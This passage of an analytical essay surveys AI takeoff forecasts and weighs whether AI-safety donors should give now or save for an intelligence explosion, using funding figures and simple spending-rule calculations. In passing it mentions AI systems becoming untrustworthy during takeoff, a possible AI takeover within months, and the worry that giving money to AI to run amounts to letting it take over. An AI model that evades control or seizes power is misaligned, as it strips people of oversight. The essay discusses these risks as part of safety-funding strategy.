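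*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, used a factor of about 0.7 and had AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had a new model with a middle estimate of 1.2 for improvements in research taste alone, meaning AI's skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they did so at least as fast as the older model had assumed. Takeoffs in the new model were faster than these factors suggest because more computing power and better coding also help. Some took a few months, while in others the self-improvement loop stalled until more computing power arrived.

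Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within one year and a 60% chance within three. Both were higher than the model's results, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy. Kokotajlo largely agreed but trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

Expectations changed sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. Their evidence includes a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives about a year after November 2026 if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives less than a year.

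Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then pack so much progress into a single year that AI would soon match the best experts in every field, by 2030 at the latest. He argues by comparison with mathematics, where AI solved famous problems before it showed much ability to ask deep questions. He thinks persistence and wide knowledge may take AI even further in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies care mostly about whether a new method works and can often test this directly.

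Tadepalli mainly doubts the step from superhuman AI researcher to expert in everything. AI may need data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly, and METR's report contains no evidence on this. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, which would explain part of the acceleration.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modelled a related obstacle. AI researchers have to predict whether a method that works in a small experiment will work at full scale, and they soon find out if they were wrong. They also have to judge whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both kinds of judgement equally quickly, the model has it beating top experts by June 2027. If it improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Takeoff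 still lasts only about a year and a half, because the gains compound once they begin.

The next table puts these estimates into the small model, with five early years and k at 10.

| Source | Estimate | Best early share |
|---|---|---|
| AXRP, on *AI 2027* | About a year | 16% |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's odds | 30% chance of less than a year | Above 16% |
| | 30% chance of one to three years | 6–16% |
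| | 40% chance of longer, or never | Below 6% |
| Lifland and colleagues, on Davidson's model | About a year | 16% |
| Cotra, simplest extrapolation | Less than a year | Above 16% |
| Patel | About a year or slightly longer | About 16% or slightly less |
| ronbodkin | About a year and a half | 11% |

Several of these estimates are close to a year, but they aren't independent. Most of the people read the same METR report, and ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's model. None of the central estimates is near one month, the takeoff length at which the best schedule in the small model spends most of the money early. The usable part of the late period could still be much shorter than takeoff. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems become untrustworthy partway through, and the company gets only two or three months of slower, safer work. If the funder can use only those months, her best early share is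 between 43 and 53%.

The obstacle in ronbodkin's model may also make a long late period less useful than it looks. Judging whether a better score means anything is a large part of alignment research. If AI is slow to learn this judgement, takeoff comes later, but AI labour also helps less with alignment. If k is 3 instead of 10, the best schedule for a one-year late period puts 51% of the spending early.

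Five early years is too many for someone who accepts the newest forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against plans that need more time than that, and also against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

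With k at 10 and a late period of one year, the best plan is to spend 3.6% of the fund in the early year if only one is left, or 3.1% a year if five are left. If the late period will last only a month, those figures rise to 31% and 14%. A shorter wait therefore changes the yearly budget little unless takeoff is also very fast. The start of the late period matters much more, because the spending rate should then jump 27-fold. AI can already do much of the work on research tasks that people can specify precisely and check easily, so a funder who accepts these inputs should already be moving to the higher rate for those tasks.

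## Whether donors should save money for the transition

People who want AI to go well own AI company shares worth far more than anyone has yet spent on alignment. In July 2026, William MacAskill of Forethought argued that large donors should keep most of their money invested until AI is rapidly improving itself. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform that mostly supports AI safety projects, replied in August that these donors should give away much of their money before 2030.

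### How much money there is

Donors give AI safety hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while companies spend hundreds of billions on AI, according to Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025). Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted over $140 million of this in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* puts current American spending on AI safety at roughly $1–2 billion. It cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated that even purely selfish people should want their country to spend at least 1.8% of its income on the problem, which would be over $500 billion a year in the United States. Jones's figure suggests that society spends far too little, but an individual donor can't use it to decide when to give.

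The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds OpenAI shares worth $180 billion, according to The Counterfactual, a newsletter on AI safety funding. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which came to about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) expected owners to be able to sell well over $100 billion of pledged shares once both companies go public. It also reported that over 1,200 employees of the two companies had signed a statement asking the White House to slow their employers down, so some of this money will probably go to AI safety.

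Holders of OpenAI and Anthropic shares have given away little of that wealth so far. In August 2026 both companies were still only planning to go public, and employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation promised about $1 billion for 2026. In *AI 161 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complained that this was less than 1% of the foundation's value and would mostly go to causes unrelated to the risks of transformative AI.

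### The case for saving

MacAskill and Tom Davidson think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Their reasons are specific to AI, unlike those in Trammell's general case for patient giving. They discussed them in a Forethought podcast, which they described as an informal conversation about early-stage research.

Their first reason is that they think a donor could plausibly earn a return of 10 to 100 times. Some investors have already earned returns in this range. One calculated in 2025 that Nvidia shares bought at the start of 2021, half with borrowed money, had grown about fortyfold. But the share price fell by about two thirds between late 2021 and late 2022, and anyone who had borrowed half the money to buy at the peak would have lost everything. Future returns near the top of the range would also require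 an enormous change in the economy. A hundredfold rise from its February valuation would make Anthropic worth $38 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

The money should also be easier to use. Charities struggle to grow quickly because they have to hire, and AI workers that fully replace human ones would remove that obstacle. A donor could then direct AI researchers towards the fields she thinks most neglected, such as defence against engineered pandemics, interpretability, or the ethics of how many people should exist. MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", because cheap intellectual labour will change prices and large institutions will be slow to adapt. For example, superintelligent medical and financial advice might at first reach only a small elite, and a donor could pay to spread it more widely.

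They therefore don't treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending. MacAskill still supports some giving now. He sees good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best early grants are often those that let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. In a draft that Manifund saw before publication, he estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of her current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. For a donor with $10 billion, 5% is about $150 million a year, and 30–50% is $0.9–1.5 billion a year.

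MacAskill and Davidson raised doubts themselves. New donors may crowd out existing ones, too much money may attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because a small donor can put all her money into the best projects available today, while a large donor would soon have to fund weaker ones. Small donors can also do some things that big foundations can't. For example, American law limits what each person may give a federal candidate to $7,000, so a campaign that relies on these donations needs many donors.

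### Crowding by other donors

Manifund predicts that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI because future donors, who expect transformative AI, mostly hold AI shares already. A boom would therefore make them richer at the same time. Many also have shares they can't sell yet.

Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding. If she waits, her money grows tenfold to $10 billion. But other donors, who were waiting to give $100 billion a year, also see their money grow tenfold. They can then give $1 trillion a year, so her $10 billion would be only about 1% of that year's funding.

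The next table compares the good she does in four situations, with the good she could do today set to 1. One column uses Cook's guess for research spending (η = 0.3), and the other assumes logarithmic returns.

| When she gives | Other donors give | Her share | Good done, Cook's returns | Good done, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| After tenfold growth, no new donors | $10 billion | 50% | 2.0 | 1 |
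| After tenfold growth, new donors give $100 billion | $110 billion | 8% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| After tenfold growth, new donors give $1 trillion | $1,010 billion | 1% | 0.10 | 0.014 |

If no new donors arrive, a donor loses nothing by waiting, even though everyone else's money has grown as fast as hers. The argument therefore depends on how much new money arrives. Manifund's figure looks too high. At $100 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation's shares and the Anthropic founders' pledges would run out in a little over two years, ignoring any growth in their value, and the foundation is now giving about $1 billion. The case with a tenth as much new money is more plausible.

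AI labour may also offset the crowding from new donors. Suppose the same spending produces ten times as much research by the transition, in line with Ord's and Christiano's guesses about late work. If returns diminish at the rate Cook uses, waiting then does 4.7 times as much good as giving now if new donors give $100 billion, and about the same amount of good as giving now if they give $1 trillion. With logarithmic returns, cheaper research doesn't strengthen the case for waiting, because it adds the same value whether or not the donor contributes. So a donor who expects crowding still has to judge how steeply returns diminish before deciding whether to give now.

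The crowding argument for giving early is strongest while Anthropic's employees still can't sell their shares. Once they have sold and started giving, a donor has lost the advantage of being early, and waiting longer does little further harm unless other people's giving keeps rising. A donor persuaded mainly by this argument should therefore give most of her early money before the employees start giving, instead of spreading it evenly until 2029.

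Coefficient Giving has acted on this reasoning in another field. In *Monthly Roundup #45* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that it and its partner Good Ventures are raising their yearly spending on GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly work on health in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion. They describe this as a one-off increase before an expected large rise in donations, partly from people selling AI shares. Mowshowitz prefers this to holding the money if Coefficient Giving has no better use for it, but worries that the sudden increase could create bad incentives.

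Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger has suggested that the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as donations surge. At $15,000, a donor whose savings had grown tenfold could still save over three times as many lives as today, while one whose savings had doubled would save a third fewer. The rising cost is a good reason for someone with ordinary investments to give early, but it may not be enough for someone who really can earn the returns MacAskill expects.

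### Selling AI shares to give sooner

In 2025, a group of AI safety advocates had already argued for giving early. They urged shareholders in the leading AI companies to immediately sell and give away most of the shares they planned to donate, even if they expected those shares to beat the market by a wide margin. The group pointed out that opponents of AI regulation often own AI and cryptocurrency investments too, so a boom would also raise the price of political influence. They also argued that money will matter less once voters care strongly about AI, because politicians will follow the voters. Finally, they thought that people worried about AI had too much of their wealth in a few companies and could keep betting on AI through public shares, which are easier to sell.

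One reader objected that donors will be wiser in a year. In his invented example, $1 given to his favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 given to it next year. But by then he may have found a better project, so he values $1.40 that he can give to anything as highly as $1.70 reserved for his current favourite. He should therefore wait if he expects a return above 40%, instead of 70%. Others replied that people mostly become wiser by trying things, so less giving this year would mean less learning. This is a good reply for new kinds of project, because other donors will learn from the results too. If other people will fund and evaluate a project anyway, a donor can learn just as much while keeping her money.

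In 2026, another advocate of early giving argued that the new large funders will at first mostly expand existing organisations, so people who give now decide which organisations those funders can choose from. Employees who can't sell their shares yet could borrow against their future giving, or arrange for another donor to fund AI safety now in return for a later gift to that donor's cause.

### How fast donors can use money well

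If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders all followed MacAskill's 5%, they would give about $3 billion a year until the end of 2029. That is several times what AI safety receives now, though much of it would go to other causes. They would give $19–32 billion a year if they followed Manifund's 30–50%. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how much money a young field can absorb than about whether giving should rise.

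Manifund argues for starting soon because both organisations and donors need practice. A new group has to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and a donor has to make grants and see which ones succeed. It thinks people who have given away little rarely succeed when they suddenly give away a lot. Two recent examples give this some support. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund made $4 million of grants in its first year and had reached over $60 million by 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which once received cryptocurrency worth $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, reportedly still holds several hundred million dollars but paid out only about $30 million in 2025.

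MacAskill can accept most of this, because he already favours early grants that increase what a donor can do later. Manifund answers that almost any good grant has this effect. An organisation that gets $2 million for ordinary research this year will be better able to use $20 million later. But a donor whose aim is preparation can stop making early grants once she has funded enough organisations and learned enough from them, which may take much less than 30% of her budget.

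Grantmaking can sometimes grow quickly. Over about a year, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants. Julian Hazell, who works there, judged that each dollar had about as much impact as before. At that scale, there were enough good projects but too few people to choose among them. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of a programme a hundred times as large.

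The Counterfactual accepts that research can't absorb billions of dollars now, but argues that politics and the media can, because those industries have experience spending such sums. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion, and a film like *Barbie* costs $200–300 million to make and market. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000. Manifund also points to politics, estimating that candidates and their supporters would spend $20 billion on the 2026 election. It adds, half-jokingly, that donors could give $100 million to its own regranting programme. Manifund has an interest in donors giving more now.

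A field can absorb money without using it well. *The AI Doc*, which the newsletter The Counterfactual calls the field's biggest media project so far, had an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews, but it took $713,480 in American cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. The newsletter concludes that campaigners should make films for streaming services, where *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media, reached 100 million households. That may be right, but a donor should test it with a few films before spending a billion dollars on more.

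Donors could also spend quickly on AI labour. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders should aim to spend $1–50 billion a year within two to three years, and that they should push hard for ways to use AI labour because hiring people alone can't use that much money in time. If this works, donors can start getting around the hiring bottleneck now, which weakens MacAskill's reason for waiting. Someone would still have to find enough tasks that suit AI.

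MacAskill's main worry is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from successive real-world attempts, which more intellectual labour can't speed up. If so, he thinks his whole argument might fail. A programme that needs three one-year trials, each building on the results of the last, has to begin by the start of 2027 to be ready in 2030. Denkenberger, a reader commenting on the forum version of Manifund's essay, gave examples of such work, including growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants this work done well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI gets close. A donor can wait to fund a project if money could later buy the same result within a few months.

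### Whether money still helps after arrival

Mowshowitz thinks MacAskill's position is "bonkers". In a passage Denkenberger quoted on the forum, he argues that money saved for later will do far less good whichever way things go. If AI has killed everyone or people have lost control, the money will be useless. If things are going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to change the outcome will have passed. He accepts that a donor can hedge, but objects that investing in AI probably also speeds up the danger.

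This leaves out the case MacAskill cares about most, in which AI labour is already powerful and the outcome is still open. Several of the takeoff estimates in the previous section suggest that this period could last about a year, but a donor could miss much of it if she needs months to recognise it, sell her shares and make grants. The objection about speeding up AI is stronger for money that goes directly to AI companies than for shares bought from another investor. Buying those shares brings the companies no new money, though higher share prices make it cheaper for them to raise more.

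Manifund raises a related objection. MacAskill suggests that a donor could have an aligned AI run her foundation. Manifund says that waiting until AI is even better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather spend the money while people still have some power. MacAskill would presumably reply that he means an AI that people have good reason to trust. But people need to pay for research on which AIs deserve that trust before they can hand the spending to one. The objection is therefore strongest for alignment and oversight, and weaker for work such as developing vaccines, where people can check the results without trusting the AI.

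The closed-form spending rule shows how much depends on this. If savings grow tenfold in three and a half years, they earn about 66% a year, compounded continuously. With η at 0.3, a funder who sees a 30% yearly chance that her money becomes useless should spend

(0.30 − 0.3 × 0.66) / 0.7 ≈ 15%

of her fund each year. At a 15% yearly chance, the result is negative and she should wait. The switch comes at about 20%.

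Suppose two donors agree that transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year. One thinks its arrival would always make her savings useless, so she should spend 15% of what remains each year. By the end of 2029, she would have spent about 39% of the money she has today, not counting investment growth on later gifts. That is within Manifund's range. The other thinks arrival would make her savings useless only half the time and would otherwise change nothing. Her yearly chance of losing the use of her savings is therefore 15%, and she should wait, which is close to MacAskill's 5%. The rule ignores new donors and assumes the high returns last, but it shows that people with identical timelines and investments can reach either answer.

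High returns and early arrival also tend to go together, as the 2025 advocates of selling pointed out. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, a donor's savings grow nineteenfold, but there is only a one in ten chance that she can still use them. With slow progress, they don't grow, but she can certainly use them. On average her money grows tenfold and she has a 55% chance of being able to use it, which seems to make a saved dollar worth $5.50. Its real expected value is

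0.5 × 19 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = $1.45,

because most of the growth comes when she can't use the money. If MacAskill is right that money stays useful, the same link works in her favour, since she becomes richest just when AI labour has most to offer.

A donor's own aims may also change, which MacAskill and Davidson call value drift. They suggest that she could protect against it by irrevocably giving her money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. She would then lose some of the freedom to act on what she learns, which was one reason to wait. Other savers never give. Americans hold over $326 billion in donor-advised funds, accounts for money already committed to charity, and in any given year more than a third of the accounts make no grants. The spending rule treats a 5% yearly chance of losing interest like any other risk that the money becomes useless. For the donor who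 expects transformative AI to end her chance to help, this risk raises the best share to spend from 15% to 22%.

### Avoiding catastrophe or improving the future

Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, traced the disagreement between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to a different question. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could still be anywhere from poor to wonderful. On this "narrow target" view, aiming for the best futures is worth much more than preventing extinction. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* presents his 2025 essay series on the subject as a complement to work on avoiding catastrophe.

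By MacAskill's estimates, published in January, a future without an AI takeover would on average achieve only about 4–7% of its possible value. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and a surviving future achieves 5% of its possible value. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.05 points to the expected value, while raising the quality of surviving futures by one point adds 0.8 points, sixteen times as much. If surviving futures achieved 80% of their possible value, the two improvements would be worth the same. These figures don't show which improvement costs less, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a one-point improvement in the quality of the future.

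Someone who accepts MacAskill's estimates has more reason to save, because people may not see how to improve the future until the intelligence explosion has begun. Donors can't put off preventing a catastrophe in the same way. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) argued that if AI will make many problems cheaper to fix, donors should first tackle the irreversible ones. A donor can leave a problem that costs $10 billion to fix today and $5 billion in ten years if it does little harm in between. The column's examples of urgent problems were lead poisoning and malnutrition in children, but a permanent loss of control over AI fits the argument even better.

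Improving the future can be urgent too. In January, MacAskill estimated about a one in five chance that fewer than 20 people would end up controlling nearly everything if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. A donor can't undo such a seizure of power with money she has saved, and the people in charge might not let her keep it. Manifund also argues for political spending partly to improve the quality of the future, by getting wise leaders into the American government during the intelligence explosion. Even a donor who cares mainly about how good the future is should therefore pay early for safeguards against a coup. She has a much better case for saving money meant for choices that will still be open afterwards, such as how to spread the benefits of AI.
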